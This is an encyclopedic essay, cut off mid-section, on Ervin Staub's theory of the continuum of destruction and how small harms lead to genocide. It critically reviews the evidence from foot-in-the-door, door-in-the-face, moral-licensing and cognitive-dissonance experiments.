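# The continuum of destruction: how small harms lead to atrocity

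## What is the continuum of destruction?

The continuum of destruction is a theory in social psychology about how people and societies come to commit atrocities. The psychologist Ervin Staub developed it in the 1980s to explain genocide, particularly how large numbers of people who have learned that murder is wrong come to take part in it or live beside it without protest. He thought that genocide is usually the last of many steps. Doing limited harm to someone changes the person who does it in ways that make greater harm easier, and it also changes the people who watch.

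Staub first set out the theory in full in *The Roots of Evil* (1989). In *Steps Along a Continuum of Destruction* (2003), he called the change that people undergo through their own actions one of the most important roots of persistent or extreme violence. In *The Roots and Prevention of Genocide and Related Mass Violence* (2012), he summarised a later version with more attention to conflicts between groups.

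### From helping to harming

Staub, born in Budapest in 1938, was six when the Nazis deported more than four hundred thousand Hungarian Jews to Auschwitz. He, his sister and his parents survived in a house protected by the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg. Wallenberg issued papers promising Hungarian Jews Swedish citizenship after the war and bought buildings where people with these papers could live. Maria Gogan, the Christian woman who looked after the children, brought food to the house. Hungarian fascists arrested her on one of these errands and nearly executed her, according to the APS Observer's *A Life Devoted to the Science of Goodness*. Staub fled to Vienna at eighteen, after Soviet troops crushed the 1956 revolution, reached the United States in 1959, and spent most of his career at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He died on 27 November 2026, aged 88, according to his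 obituary in the Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Ervin Staub* (2026).

He spent the first part of that career studying why some people help a stranger and others don't, and had not yet worked on genocide. In *The Use of Role Playing and Induction in Children's Learning of Helping*, Staub (1971) had kindergarten children act out scenes in which one child needed help and another gave it. Some children were told how help benefits the person who receives it, either instead of acting out the scenes or in addition to it. Girls who had acted out the scenes later made more attempts to help when they heard sounds of distress from the next room than girls who had not, and boys who had acted them out shared more candy. Both effects were still present a week later. Pointing out the benefits of help had little effect.

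In further studies, Staub and his colleagues had children help others. Some taught a younger child, and others wrote letters to children in hospital or made toys for them. Afterwards, they helped more than children who had spent the same time on similar activities that helped no one. Staub concluded that people learn to be helpful partly by helping. He called this "learning by doing", a change in a person's values, self-image and habits that results from their own actions.

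In the summer of 1979 Staub began to read seriously about the Holocaust, and it struck him that harming people could lead to more harm, just as helping them could lead to more help. He argued that people draw conclusions from their own actions. A girl who has made a toy for a sick child may conclude that she is a helpful person and that sick children deserve her trouble. A guard who has hit a prisoner may conclude that he is a tough man and that the prisoner is not worth much. The less people were forced to act, the more readily they see the act as their own and draw such conclusions. Staub also pointed to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people are more willing to grant a large request after granting a small one. Researchers had shown this with requests as harmless as putting up a sign on a lawn.

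His adult examples came from the rescuers of Jews in occupied Europe. Some had agreed to hide a family for a day or two and kept them for years. The German businessman Oscar Schindler went to Poland to get rich on a confiscated factory and Jewish slave labour. He talked to his workers, did them small favours, then larger ones, and eventually risked his life and spent everything he had to save twelve hundred of them.

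This evidence is only suggestive as support for a theory of genocide. In the 1971 experiment, girls changed on one measure and boys on another, which is less convincing than if both had changed on both. The rescuers' histories describe people who kept helping, and someone who helped once and then stopped is unlikely to appear in the record. Most importantly, the children were helping, so the idea that harming others changes the person who does it in the same way was, at this stage, an analogy.

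### What counts as genocide

The United Nations convention of 1948 defines genocide as acts intended to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The definition leaves out political groups because the Soviet Union and other states objected to including them. Staub included them in his own definition, which covered any attempt to wipe out a group defined by race, ethnicity, religion, culture or politics, either by murdering its members or by making it impossible for them to survive. He used the term "mass killing" for cases in which the perpetrators do not aim to destroy the entire group, or in which they kill a great many people with only a loose idea of who counts as the enemy. He saw no reason to think that political killings differed psychologically from others, and he thought they had become the main form of genocide in his time.

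The definition matters for Staub's choice of cases because two of the four had political victims. He gave most space to the Holocaust, in which Nazi Germany killed about six million Jews. The second case was the genocide of the Armenians in Turkey in 1915–16, which probably killed more than 800,000 people. The third was Cambodia under the communist Khmer Rouge between 1975 and 1979, where one to two million people died by execution and starvation. The fourth was the "disappearances" in Argentina after the military coup of 1976, when the armed forces kidnapped, tortured and killed between 9,000 and 30,000 people they believed were leftists. By his definitions, Argentina was a mass killing and the other three were genocides. Staub later added that while violence is still growing, nobody can tell whether it will become mass killing or genocide, and that mass killing can be a step toward genocide.

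He picked these four cases because they differ so much. The Nazis used railways, offices and gas chambers, while the Khmer Rouge killed people of their own ethnic group by direct, primitive methods. Staub reasoned that if such different events had similar origins, the similarities were probably important. This reasoning is sensible but limited, because all four cases ended in mass killing and so cannot show how often a society takes the same early steps and then stops. He conceded that an exhaustive test of his theory was not possible and claimed only "significant confirmation" from the match between the four.

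### Where the progression starts

Small cruelties are common but rarely lead to genocide, so learning by doing cannot fully explain why genocide happens. Something else must push a society toward it and keep that society from turning back.

In the 1989 version, the process is driven by what Staub calls "difficult life conditions", meaning economic collapse, political disorder, war, or social change fast enough to disorient people. Germany in 1932, for example, had 7.5 million people out of work. People in such conditions need security, self-respect, the company of others and an explanation of what is happening to them, and they can usually do little about the real causes. Blaming another group partly meets these needs, even though it doesn't improve the economy. It offers an explanation, makes people's own group look better by comparison, and gives them something to join. An ideology that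 promises a better world and names the people who stand in its way meets these needs more fully.

Poverty itself does not seem to be the trigger. The political scientist Barbara Harff compared conditions across many societies and found no association between poverty and genocide. Staub replied that case histories point to deteriorating conditions and inequality between groups. He also came to treat conflict between groups as a separate starting point. Hutus and Tutsis in Rwanda had a long history of conflict over power and wealth before the 1994 genocide, whereas Germans and Jews had no such history except in the minds of the Nazis.

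Staub thought that whether hard times turn people against a particular group depends on their culture. The most important factor is prior devaluation, which means having come to see a person or group as worth less, or as deserving what they suffer. A society that has despised a group for centuries already has a scapegoat. He believed the groups most at risk are those that others see as morally bad or threatening but that do fairly well, as Jews did in Germany, Armenians in Turkey and Tutsis in Rwanda. The next most important factor is strong respect for authority, because people who have always followed leaders look for a new one in a crisis and are unlikely to oppose him when he turns on a minority. A society with little variety of opinion is more dangerous than one where people are used to disagreement. A society is also more dangerous if its members feel superior but have hidden doubts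 about their own worth.

The remaining condition is the passivity of bystanders. A bystander is a person, group or state that witnesses harm without being its perpetrator or victim, so the term covers both a neighbour across the street and a foreign government that says nothing. Staub regarded early protest as the most promising way to interrupt the progression, and he saw the absence of protest as close to permission.

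None of these conditions is enough alone, and Staub argued only that together they make genocide more likely. Hindsight may have shaped his account. He noted that when the Dreyfus affair divided France in the 1890s, an observer could have expected the French to persecute their Jews just as readily as the Germans. He explained the different outcomes by arguing that antisemitism had deeper roots in Germany, where the medieval persecutions had been especially cruel, and that Germany had a long authoritarian tradition while France had its Revolution. He may well be right, but historians could easily have found similar roots in French history if the genocide had happened there.

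### What doing harm changes

Suppose a shopkeeper in Germany in 1934 dismisses a Jewish employee. No law yet requires him to, but Staub noted that many firms acted ahead of the law. The shopkeeper does not think of himself as cruel. Like most people, he learned as a child that he has some responsibility for the welfare of others, and he assumes that the world is roughly fair. The dismissal conflicts with both beliefs. Psychologists call the discomfort of such a conflict between beliefs and conduct cognitive dissonance. He could relieve it by taking the employee back, or by self-justification, which means changing his view of the act, its victim or himself until the act seems acceptable.

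The easiest view for the shopkeeper to change is probably his view of the employee. Just-world thinking, the tendency to assume that people who suffer must have earned it, helps him do this. Experimenters have observed this tendency in people who merely watch someone receive electric shocks. The shopkeeper can reason that if the world is fair and the man has lost his job, there must have been something wrong with the man. Thinking this also spares the shopkeeper the pain of sympathy. Staub reported two exceptions. A minority of people in such experiments blame the experimenter, and people do not devalue a victim whose innocence is beyond doubt. But he asked how Jews or communists could ever prove themselves innocent of faults that their accusers believed were part of their nature.

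The shopkeeper also comes to see himself as someone who can be hard when necessary. Further acts of the same kind, which would once have been out of character, now fit his view of himself, and each one gives him more to justify.

People also get used to what they do and see. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the camps, was revolted when he first saw the bodies of massacred Jews. Staub, following Hannah Arendt's account, wrote that Eichmann overrode the feeling for the sake of ideology, loyalty and his career, and that it eventually went away.

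Leaders make this easier by taking responsibility themselves. Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, told his men that he and Hitler would answer for everything they did. In Argentina, superior officers signed a release form for each kidnapping. Staub thought this mattered a good deal, but he did not believe that obedience explains genocide. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an authority figure got ordinary people to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and many readers concluded that obedience was the main source of human destructiveness. Staub objected that most perpetrators joined their leaders willingly, because they shared their culture, hardships and, increasingly, aims.

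As devaluation continues, people may stop applying moral rules to the victims at all, which is called moral exclusion. They can still be honest and kind to everyone they haven't excluded. Staub described a related process called moral equilibration, in which someone who wants to do something that one of his principles forbids shifts to another principle that allows it. For example, loyalty or the good of the nation may override the rule against killing. People often do this without noticing, and with practice it becomes automatic.

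The changes described so far are psychological, but they also take outward form in new laws, government offices for dealing with the victims, and paramilitary groups. Staub counted these as part of the progression, and in the earlier book he had argued that even an intention to commit genocide cannot fully develop without a machinery for carrying it out. These institutions also divide the work, so a clerk who draws up railway timetables can keep his mind on the timetables. Staub thought this separation was mainly useful to people who were not yet fully converted, and that most perpetrators need it less over time because their beliefs come to match their work.

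The continuum ends in a reversal of morality, where killing the victims is considered right. Staub quoted testimony about a Nazi at the Belzec extermination camp. When someone suggested burning the corpses in case a later generation viewed the killings differently, the Nazi replied that they should instead bury bronze tablets with the bodies, recording who had the courage to do the work.

Another force operates late in the process. The psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that people try harder as they get closer to a goal, and Staub used this "goal gradient" to explain why Germany put so much effort into killing Jews while it was losing the war. Eichmann was still trying to deport Jews from Hungary when Soviet troops were just outside Budapest. Staub also suggested that killing gave men who were about to lose everything a last feeling of power, and the history he cites doesn't show which explanation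 is right.

He did not claim that these changes come in a fixed order. Several go on at once, and he wrote that a reversal of morality happens "often" or that it "may" happen. This makes the theory more plausible as history but harder to refute, since no particular sequence of events would contradict it.

### Leaders and bystanders change too

Staub thought that leaders go through this process too, and don't simply move everyone else by degrees toward a goal they had from the beginning. People who have to persuade others of an opinion tend to come to believe it more firmly themselves, and those who write propaganda or draft measures against a minority do this every day. Leaders are also influenced by the violence itself. When Germans murdered Jews at random and looted their shops, Nazi leaders concluded that further official measures were necessary. Staub held that leaders can draw such conclusions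 even from violence they instigated.

Bystanders' own inaction can change how they think. A German who stopped greeting a Jewish friend needed a reason, and fear was a good one, but Staub did not think fear could explain how widely Germans took part or how many came to like the system. Watching people suffer day after day without helping them is uncomfortable in much the same way as hurting them. Bystanders can feel better by deciding that the victims deserve it, or that the authorities must know what they are doing. Small acts of conformity add to the change. Staub cited Bruno Bettelheim's account of an opponent of the Nazis who struggled inwardly over the compulsory greeting "Heil Hitler", and he thought that even such slight participation could reorganise a person's outlook.

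Silence also influences how others judge the situation. People hide their feelings in public, so each person in a crowd may see the others' calm faces and conclude that nothing is seriously wrong. Those in charge draw conclusions from silence too. Hitler took the lack of response to the persecution, in Germany and abroad, as proof that the whole world wanted what only he had the courage to do.

### Pauses, conquest and responsibility

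Staub thought that destruction progresses unevenly, although the word "continuum" suggests a smooth slope. He wrote in 1989 that the progression sometimes takes decades or centuries, and in 2012 he was more explicit that it can stop altogether and start again when conditions change. In Turkey, a mass killing of Armenians in 1894–96 came before the genocide of 1915–16. In Rwanda, several massacres of Tutsis came before the genocide of 1994. The Nazis revived identifying marks, such as the yellow star, that had been used centuries earlier.

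This concession is bigger than it may appear. A soldier of twenty who killed Armenians in 1915 was a baby, or not yet born, during the earlier massacres, so the memory of his own earlier deeds could not have prepared him. Staub's answer is that what has developed stays in the "deep structure" of the culture, by which he meant things like images of the victims, habits of discrimination, and the knowledge that such killing is possible. That is reasonable, but it means that a society passes on the attitudes left by earlier harm to people who have done nothing yet. In the children's experiments, people changed through their own actions. These are different mechanisms, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

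Staub also thought his model fits some killings less well. Settlers in North and South America killed Indians mainly for their land. In Paraguay the Aché became "inconvenient" once new roads through the jungle raised the value of the land they lived on. Rulers such as Stalin have killed on a huge scale to protect their power, in times that were not unusually hard and with only a vague idea of who the enemy was. Long psychological preparation doesn't seem necessary to explain why people take valuable land from those too weak to defend it. Staub maintained that the model still applies in part, since the killers in such cases always despise their victims. But we would also expect contempt if people first decided to take the land and then looked for an excuse.

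He also did not think that everyone starts from the same place. Some people seek out the role of perpetrator, or their superiors choose them for it, because of the kind of person they already are. He thought that even these people change along the way.

He insisted that perpetrators are responsible for what they do, because he feared that readers would take an explanation of how killers come to kill for an excuse. Perpetrators make many decisions along the way, great and small, and he argued that they could have made different ones. He wrote that the earlier steps did not make the last one inevitable in any of his four cases. He acknowledged that much of the choosing happens without awareness, and he would not blame a man who grew up among headhunters for hunting heads. But he held individuals in modern societies answerable, because even violent modern societies teach their members rules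 against violence.

That is in some tension with a passage in Other Voices, where Staub wrote that perpetrators become so committed to their course that only witnesses and bystanders can check it. If only other people can stop a perpetrator, it is unclear in what sense he is still choosing. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to distinguish early choices from later ones. Early on, a person has real alternatives that require little sacrifice, and if he passes them up, he is responsible for the narrower choice he faces later.

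### Three claims to test

Staub presented his account as a single story. It contains at least three claims, and each could be true or false without the others.

1. Doing a small harm makes it more likely that the same person or group will later do a larger one.
2. It does so by changing the agent: what he believes about the victim, how he sees himself, what he is willing to do.
3. At the start, the agent would have refused to commit the final act.

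Larger harms tend to come after smaller ones, but this order does not show that the smaller harms make the larger ones more likely. A government that hates a minority will probably begin with insults and boycotts and go on to worse simply because worse things take longer to organise. In that case, hatred causes both the boycott and the killing, and the boycott does not make the killing more likely. Testing the claim requires comparing people or groups who were alike to begin with, some of whom did the small harm and some of whom did not. Experimenters can arrange this for mild harms but not for genocide, where the best substitute is to count how many of the societies that took the early steps went further.

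Staub believed that doing a small harm changes the agent's own values. This is an example of what people now call value drift, a gradual change in what an agent aims at or will accept, without a deliberate decision to change. His claim is stronger than the claim that small harms raise the risk of greater ones, because that risk could rise while the agent's values stayed the same. When Hitler persecuted the Jews and met little protest, he learned something about what he could get away with, and a ruler whose aims had not changed would have learned it too. A man may also go further because he is now in a unit where refusing has become awkward or dangerous. If Staub is right, some of the change in the agent should remain after the pressure and rewards are gone.

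The claim about refusal is what makes the theory disturbing. It is also the hardest to check, because it concerns what someone would have done in a situation he was not in. It looks false for some perpetrators. Staub himself discussed a collection of 581 autobiographical essays by early members of the Nazi Party, many of whom, especially the stormtroopers, seem to have enjoyed violence before they joined. These men may have needed an opportunity to be violent more than they needed to change.

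In one of Staub's examples, though, the man did refuse at first. An American veteran of the Vietnam War told the psychologist Seymour Epstein that he had been ordered to fire on a group of civilians while flying over them in a helicopter. He did not fire. The helicopter circled and the order came again, but he still did not fire. Then the officer threatened him with a court-martial, and on the next pass he obeyed. He vomited and was deeply distressed. Before long, he said, shooting at civilians had become like shooting at targets in a gallery, and he had begun to enjoy it. Staub had the story second-hand and it concerns only one man, but it includes both a clear refusal and a thorough change. However, the man obeyed only after he was threatened. Staub supposed that his training and earlier steps had prepared him to give in to the threat, but we can't tell from the story whether they had.

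## Does agreeing to something small lead people to agree to something larger?

Staub claims that a small harm makes a larger one more likely. For sixty years, psychologists have tested a similar idea about harmless requests, that agreeing to a small favour makes people more likely to agree to a big one. They ask people for a small favour, later ask for a big one, and compare the answers with those of people who heard only the big request. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reported the first two such experiments, both in Palo Alto, California, and named the result the foot-in-the-door effect.

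### The home inspection and the lawn sign

In the first experiment, a caller from a supposed consumer group phoned women chosen at random from the telephone directory and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later, the caller asked them to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify all their household products. Of the 36 women who got the soap survey, 19 (52.8%) agreed to this much larger request, compared with 8 (22.2%) of the 36 women who heard only the request for an inspection.

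The women might have agreed simply because they already knew the caller. To check this, Freedman and Fraser had the caller describe the organisation and its survey to another group without asking for anything, and 27.8% of these women later accepted the inspection. In a fourth group, the caller asked whether the women would answer some questions, but then said he was only lining up respondents, and 33.3% later accepted. Neither figure differs reliably from the 22.2% among women who had no earlier call, so acquaintance doesn't explain much. Doing the favour seems to have mattered more than agreeing to do it, but 19 women accepted the inspection after doing the favour and 12 after only agreeing to it, a difference that could be chance.

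The groups were alike to begin with, so we can infer that roughly three in ten women accepted the inspection but would have refused it if the caller had asked outright. This is a very mild version of what Staub thought happens to perpetrators, who end up doing something they would have refused to do at the start.

In the second experiment, a researcher asked householders to put a large, badly lettered road-safety sign in their front yards for a week or more. The sign would have hidden most of the house. Two weeks earlier, a different researcher had asked most of them for something small.

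| Small request two weeks earlier | Householders | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Display a three-inch safe-driving sign | 25 | 76.0% |
| Sign a petition for safe driving | 23 | 47.8% |
| Display a three-inch "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The 47.4% is more surprising than the better-known 76%, because a petition about scenery has nothing to do with road safety, and signing one is very different from having a billboard on the lawn. Even so, people the researchers had asked to sign the petition were almost three times as likely to accept the billboard as people they had not previously approached.

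Retellings usually leave out two facts about the method. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a blog post for psychology teachers, points out that the percentages include everyone who heard the small request, even those who refused it. About a third of the women refused the soap survey, and none of them later accepted the inspection. In the lawn-sign experiment, Freedman and Fraser did not report how many people agreed to the small request, though some textbooks claim that nearly everyone did.

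Keeping the refusers in was the right decision. Dropping them would have left a group of women who were more obliging, on average, than the control group, so the experiment would have shown an effect even if the soap questions had done nothing. But keeping them means that the 76% who accepted a large sign is a percentage of everyone first asked to put up a small one, including those who refused.

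The other omission is more damaging. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of houses to each condition, so neighbours all got the same small request. Neighbours tend to be alike, and they talk to each other. If a car had recently hit a child on one of the streets, many people there might have wanted a road-safety sign regardless of what they had been asked two weeks before. Assigning 112 householders one by one would probably have spread such people across the conditions, but assigning a much smaller number of blocks may not have. The results are therefore less certain than one would expect from a sample of 112.

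### How large is the effect?

Later experiments have mostly found a much smaller effect or none. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and called the effect replicable but weak. Nearly half of the studies had found either no effect or the reverse. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) estimated the correlation between hearing a small request and agreeing to the large one at .17, even under the best conditions. That is roughly the difference between 58% of people agreeing after a small request and 42% agreeing without one. The correlation was about .32 in Freedman and Fraser's inspection experiment, and about .59 in their comparison between the matching signs and no earlier request.

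Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the inspection experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003, the small request raised consent in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. They noted that no later study had matched the size of the original effect. They also found that people had become less willing to comply over the ten years, which may partly explain the weaker effect. Few people today would let a group of strange men search their cupboards because of a phone call, and a small favour can't do much to raise consent to a request that almost everyone refuses. The replication is better evidence against this procedure than against the effect in general.

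Some recent work suggests that it matters why people agree to the small request. In *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022) had students at a Swiss university read a story about either helping an old person or impressing a job interviewer. They then asked some students to wear a badge that read "I support blood donation", and invited all of them to spend a few hours promoting blood donation. Among students who had read about helping, those with a badge had about four times the odds of volunteering as those without one. Among students who had read about the interview, the badge made no clear difference, but the gap between the two results was not statistically significant. When Moussaoui and colleagues pooled this study with two others, the small act generally raised support after a story about helping, and either had no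 effect or lowered support after a story about making an impression.

Together, these results suggest that the effect exists, is usually small, and often fails to appear.

### Why might a small favour have this effect?

Freedman and Fraser thought that doing the small favour changes how people see themselves. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people learn what they are like partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Bem's theory is very close to Staub's idea of learning by doing, so the evidence on it bears directly on Staub's theory.

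If the theory is right, people who have an outside reason for doing the small favour should not draw conclusions about themselves from it. Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested this in 1979 by phoning people to ask for a five-minute conversation about pedestrian safety, and offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, another caller asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. The request was accepted by 64.3% of those who had talked without being offered money, 33.3% of those who had been offered money, and 45% of people who had received no earlier call. Dillard and colleagues also found that the effect depended on whether the small request came with an incentive. Both results fit Staub's view that unforced acts change people most.

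Refusing a request should also affect how people see themselves. Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested this in a field experiment reported in *To comply or not comply*. They asked 30 people to answer eight questions by telephone, which almost everyone will do, and 32 others to answer fifty, which almost everyone refuses. Another organisation later asked both groups to answer thirty questions. People who had accepted the short survey were more willing than a control group, and people who had refused the long one were less willing than the control group.

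The direct evidence that a changed self-image explains the effect is weaker. In 1995, Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured people's views of themselves after a small favour and then made a larger request. On average, the favour made people rate themselves as more altruistic and made them more likely to agree, but the people whose self-image had changed were not the ones who became more willing. Jerry Burger and David Caldwell found a link between self-image and agreement in 2003, after asking people to write a short statement in support of the homeless. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, knew of no other study that had found this link, and suspected that filling in a questionnaire about altruism might have made people think about how altruistic they were.

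His main objection is that people receive many other requests between the small one and the large one. He had twelve students keep a diary of everything people asked them to do, and they recorded an average of 9.3 requests a day, of which they granted 76%. Twelve others, who reported by text message, received 11.8 a day and granted 62%. In the experiments, the large request came an average of 4.4 days after the small one, so a typical participant probably dealt with forty or fifty other requests in between and refused quite a few. It is hard to see why answering a few questions about soap should change someone's self-image when all these other decisions do not.

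The petition about scenery worked even though it concerned a different issue from the large request. A later experiment, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, also found that it made no difference whether the two requests concerned the same issue. Similarity should matter a great deal if people draw the conclusion about themselves only when the large request reminds them of a similar one they granted. Dillard and colleagues did not find that more demanding first favours had a larger effect, although people ought to learn more about themselves from granting a demanding favour. They concluded that self-perception theory was seriously flawed.

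Another explanation is that people like to be consistent, whether or not they have changed their view of themselves. In 1995, Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom used a questionnaire to measure how much people valued consistency, and later asked them to answer fifty survey questions. Among those who valued it highly, 66% agreed if they had first answered three questions about television, and 50% agreed if they had not. Among the others, 68% agreed after the three questions and 71% agreed without them. This supports the explanation, but the people who cared less about consistency were more willing to do the long survey even without the small request, so it had less room to affect them.

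People might also feel committed to the person who asked, but this can't explain the lawn-sign result, because a different researcher made the large request. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that asking for a small favour first raised consent to a larger one if two days passed or if someone else made the second request. When the same person made the larger request immediately, people were less likely to agree than if they had heard only that request. They may have felt that the requester was taking advantage of them.

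A small favour may also take away an excuse. Someone who has just answered eight questions can't easily say that she never takes part in surveys. But the householders in Palo Alto didn't have to explain a refusal to a stranger who, as far as they knew, had never heard of the earlier request. Any inconsistency would have bothered only them, so the loss of an excuse is hard to distinguish here from a preference for consistency.

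Robert Rittle suggested in 1981 that people change their view of helping rather than of themselves. In his experiment, people who had helped a child with a vending machine rated themselves as hardly more altruistic afterwards, but they were less worried that helping a stranger would lead to trouble. If so, people can go from a small act to a large one without changing their values, because the small one turned out to be easy. The same could be true of harm, as when Hitler's actions met little protest.

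Burger (1999) reviewed the research in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* and argued that several processes operate at once, including self-perception, consistency, commitment, and resistance to pressure. Some of these make people more willing to agree and others make them less willing, which would explain why the results vary so much. Because several processes could be at work, a rise in consent alone does not show that the person has changed in the way Staub described.

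### Refusing first can also raise consent

People are also more likely to grant a moderate request if they have just refused a huge one. In 1975, Cialdini and his colleagues asked people to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and just under 17% agreed. They first asked other people to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for two years. All of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. The researchers called this the door-in-the-face effect and attributed it to reciprocity, meaning that people feel they should make a concession when the requester settles for less.

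This experiment has held up better than Freedman and Fraser's. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated it and found rates of consent similar to those of 1975. They approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus, according to the researchers' account for SPSP, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. Across the literature, however, the average effect is small, and it is clearer for verbal agreement than for behaviour. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of .126 for verbal agreement and a statistically non-significant .052 for actual behaviour. A more recent meta-analysis, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, found correlations of .14 and .08.

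Snyder and Cunningham found instead that people became less willing after a refusal. The results probably differ because of timing and who made the second request. Dillard and colleagues found that the door-in-the-face effect appeared only when the second request followed quickly, whereas delay made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. The obligation to return a concession fades with time, and it doesn't extend to a stranger who has conceded nothing.

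The zoo trip result matters for Staub's theory because it shows that what came before a request can strongly affect whether people agree to it, without changing them in any lasting way. The people who agreed to the trip had just refused to help, so they can hardly have inferred from their own behaviour that they were helpful. A historian who sees officials accept one measure after another should therefore consider whether some of them were accepting what looked like a compromise.

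### Do good deeds license bad ones?

Researchers have also studied moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. If this is right, a good act can make a bad one more likely, whereas Staub expected helping to lead to more helping.

In an influential 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller asked students to choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The best applicant stood out clearly and was a white woman, a black man or a white man, depending on the condition. The other four were always white men. Choosing the woman or the black man was meant to give students evidence that they were not prejudiced. The students then imagined hiring either a sales representative to deal with building contractors or a police officer for a town where the force was hostile to black colleagues. Those who had the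 chance to choose the woman or the black man were more willing to say that the job suited a man or a white person better. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the experiment online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. In the police scenario, they found almost no effect, at most 0.08 standard deviations. In the sales scenario, the effect reversed, and people who had seen the outstanding woman favoured men 0.38 standard deviations less. The wider evidence is also uncertain. Meta-analyses had put the average licensing effect between 0.18 and 0.32, but after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, one estimate was 0.18 and another was slightly below zero.

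Xiao and colleagues could not tell whether choosing the best applicant had made people feel unprejudiced, and licensing may be stronger when someone is watching. For now, though, licensing is not a strong objection to the idea that people tend to continue as they began. The reversed result in the sales scenario fits that idea, but it is weak support because nobody had predicted it and it did not appear in the other scenario.

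### From favours to harm

The requests in the foot-in-the-door experiments were for favours. Dillard and colleagues found that both ways of making two requests worked only when agreeing would benefit other people or a good cause. This is a serious problem for using the experiments as evidence about atrocity, because if doing a small favour works by making people feel helpful, it should make them less willing to hurt someone.

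Freedman and Fraser suggested that a person who agrees to a small request may come to see himself as someone "who agrees to requests made by strangers" and "who cooperates with good causes". Someone who has become more agreeable to strangers might also agree to do harm, but someone who has become more devoted to good causes would probably refuse unless he believed the harm served one. The experiments can't distinguish these two changes, because strangers made the requests, all for fairly worthy purposes.

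Magdalena Paska came closer to the question in 2002, although she studied the door-in-the-face effect. She asked drivers at a supermarket to sign a petition to abolish parking spaces for disabled people, and 37.5% signed. She first asked other drivers to help collect signatures. They all refused, and only 12.5% of them then signed the petition. When the request was to do something wrong, asking for a lot first seems to have made people wary. Staub would expect a small request not to have this effect, but Paska didn't test whether signing such a petition made people more willing to do something worse.

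The experiments also stop after one step, and most of them measure whether people agree to a request, not whether they carry it out. Two thirds of the Swiss students who accepted a badge never wore it. Most importantly, the householders who accepted a sign had not hurt anyone, so they were under no pressure to blame a victim or justify cruelty. Psychologists have looked for these pressures in experiments on cognitive dissonance.

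## Do people come to think worse of those they harm?

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In a 1959 experiment, he and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those paid $20 did. Festinger argued that $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie, but someone who has lied for $1 can only feel comfortable by deciding that it wasn't much of a lie.

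Hurting someone can create a conflict like that of the shopkeeper who dismissed his Jewish employee. Suppose a student who considers himself kind calls a stranger dull for no good reason. The student can resolve the conflict by deciding that the stranger really is dull.

If this is what happens, the student should lower his opinion of the stranger more when he was free to refuse, because under orders he could blame whoever gave them. He should have less need to lower it if he can apologise or take the insult back. His self-esteem should matter too, since someone who already thinks he is cruel doesn't need to explain why he insulted a stranger. This implies that people who think of themselves as decent will be the quickest to despise their victims.

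### Experiments on insults and electric shocks

In 1960, Keith Davis and Edward Jones tested the predictions about choice and making amends. Students listened to an interview with another student and then read him a harsh evaluation as if it were their own, telling him he was shallow, untrustworthy and dull. Davis and Jones led some of them to feel they had chosen to do this, and gave the others no choice. Some also expected to meet him afterwards, when they could explain that they hadn't meant it. The students who came to like him less were mainly those who felt they had chosen to read the evaluation and did not expect to meet him.

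David Glass tested the prediction about self-esteem in 1964. He gave students false personality test results to make them think better or worse of themselves, then had them give another student what they believed were electric shocks. Liking for the victim fell most among students who thought well of themselves and felt they had been free to refuse.

In 1968, Ellen Berscheid and her colleagues found that students who had given someone a painful shock thought less of him afterwards, unless they expected him to have a turn at shocking them. They apparently had less to justify if he could retaliate. Victims of genocide rarely can, which suggests that their powerlessness makes contempt for them more likely.

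The victims in these experiments were strangers whom the participants had no earlier reason to despise. In 1973, Irwin Katz, Glass and Sheldon Cohen ran an experiment closer to Staub's cases, where the victims belong to a group that people already look down on. The researchers had white students give strong or mild shocks to a black or a white partner. The students' opinions of their partner fell most when the partner was black and the shocks were strong.

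Outside a laboratory, people who hurt someone often already disliked that person. In these experiments, the researchers decided what each participant would do, so any later difference in liking should come from the harm or the conditions under which it happened.

However, the experiments were small by modern standards, and nobody appears to have repeated the ones on choice and self-esteem on a large scale. They may also be biased by leaving out students who refused to insult the stranger. The students who liked him most were probably the most likely to refuse, so leaving them out would make the free group look more hostile. Freedman and Fraser avoided this bias by counting people who refused the small request.

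### People who only watch

In 1966, Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons asked whether people also look down on victims they have not harmed. They had Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in mind and wanted to know how societies that produce cruelty and suffering keep the support of ordinary people. Their answer was just-world thinking, which they traced to a need to believe the world is fair.

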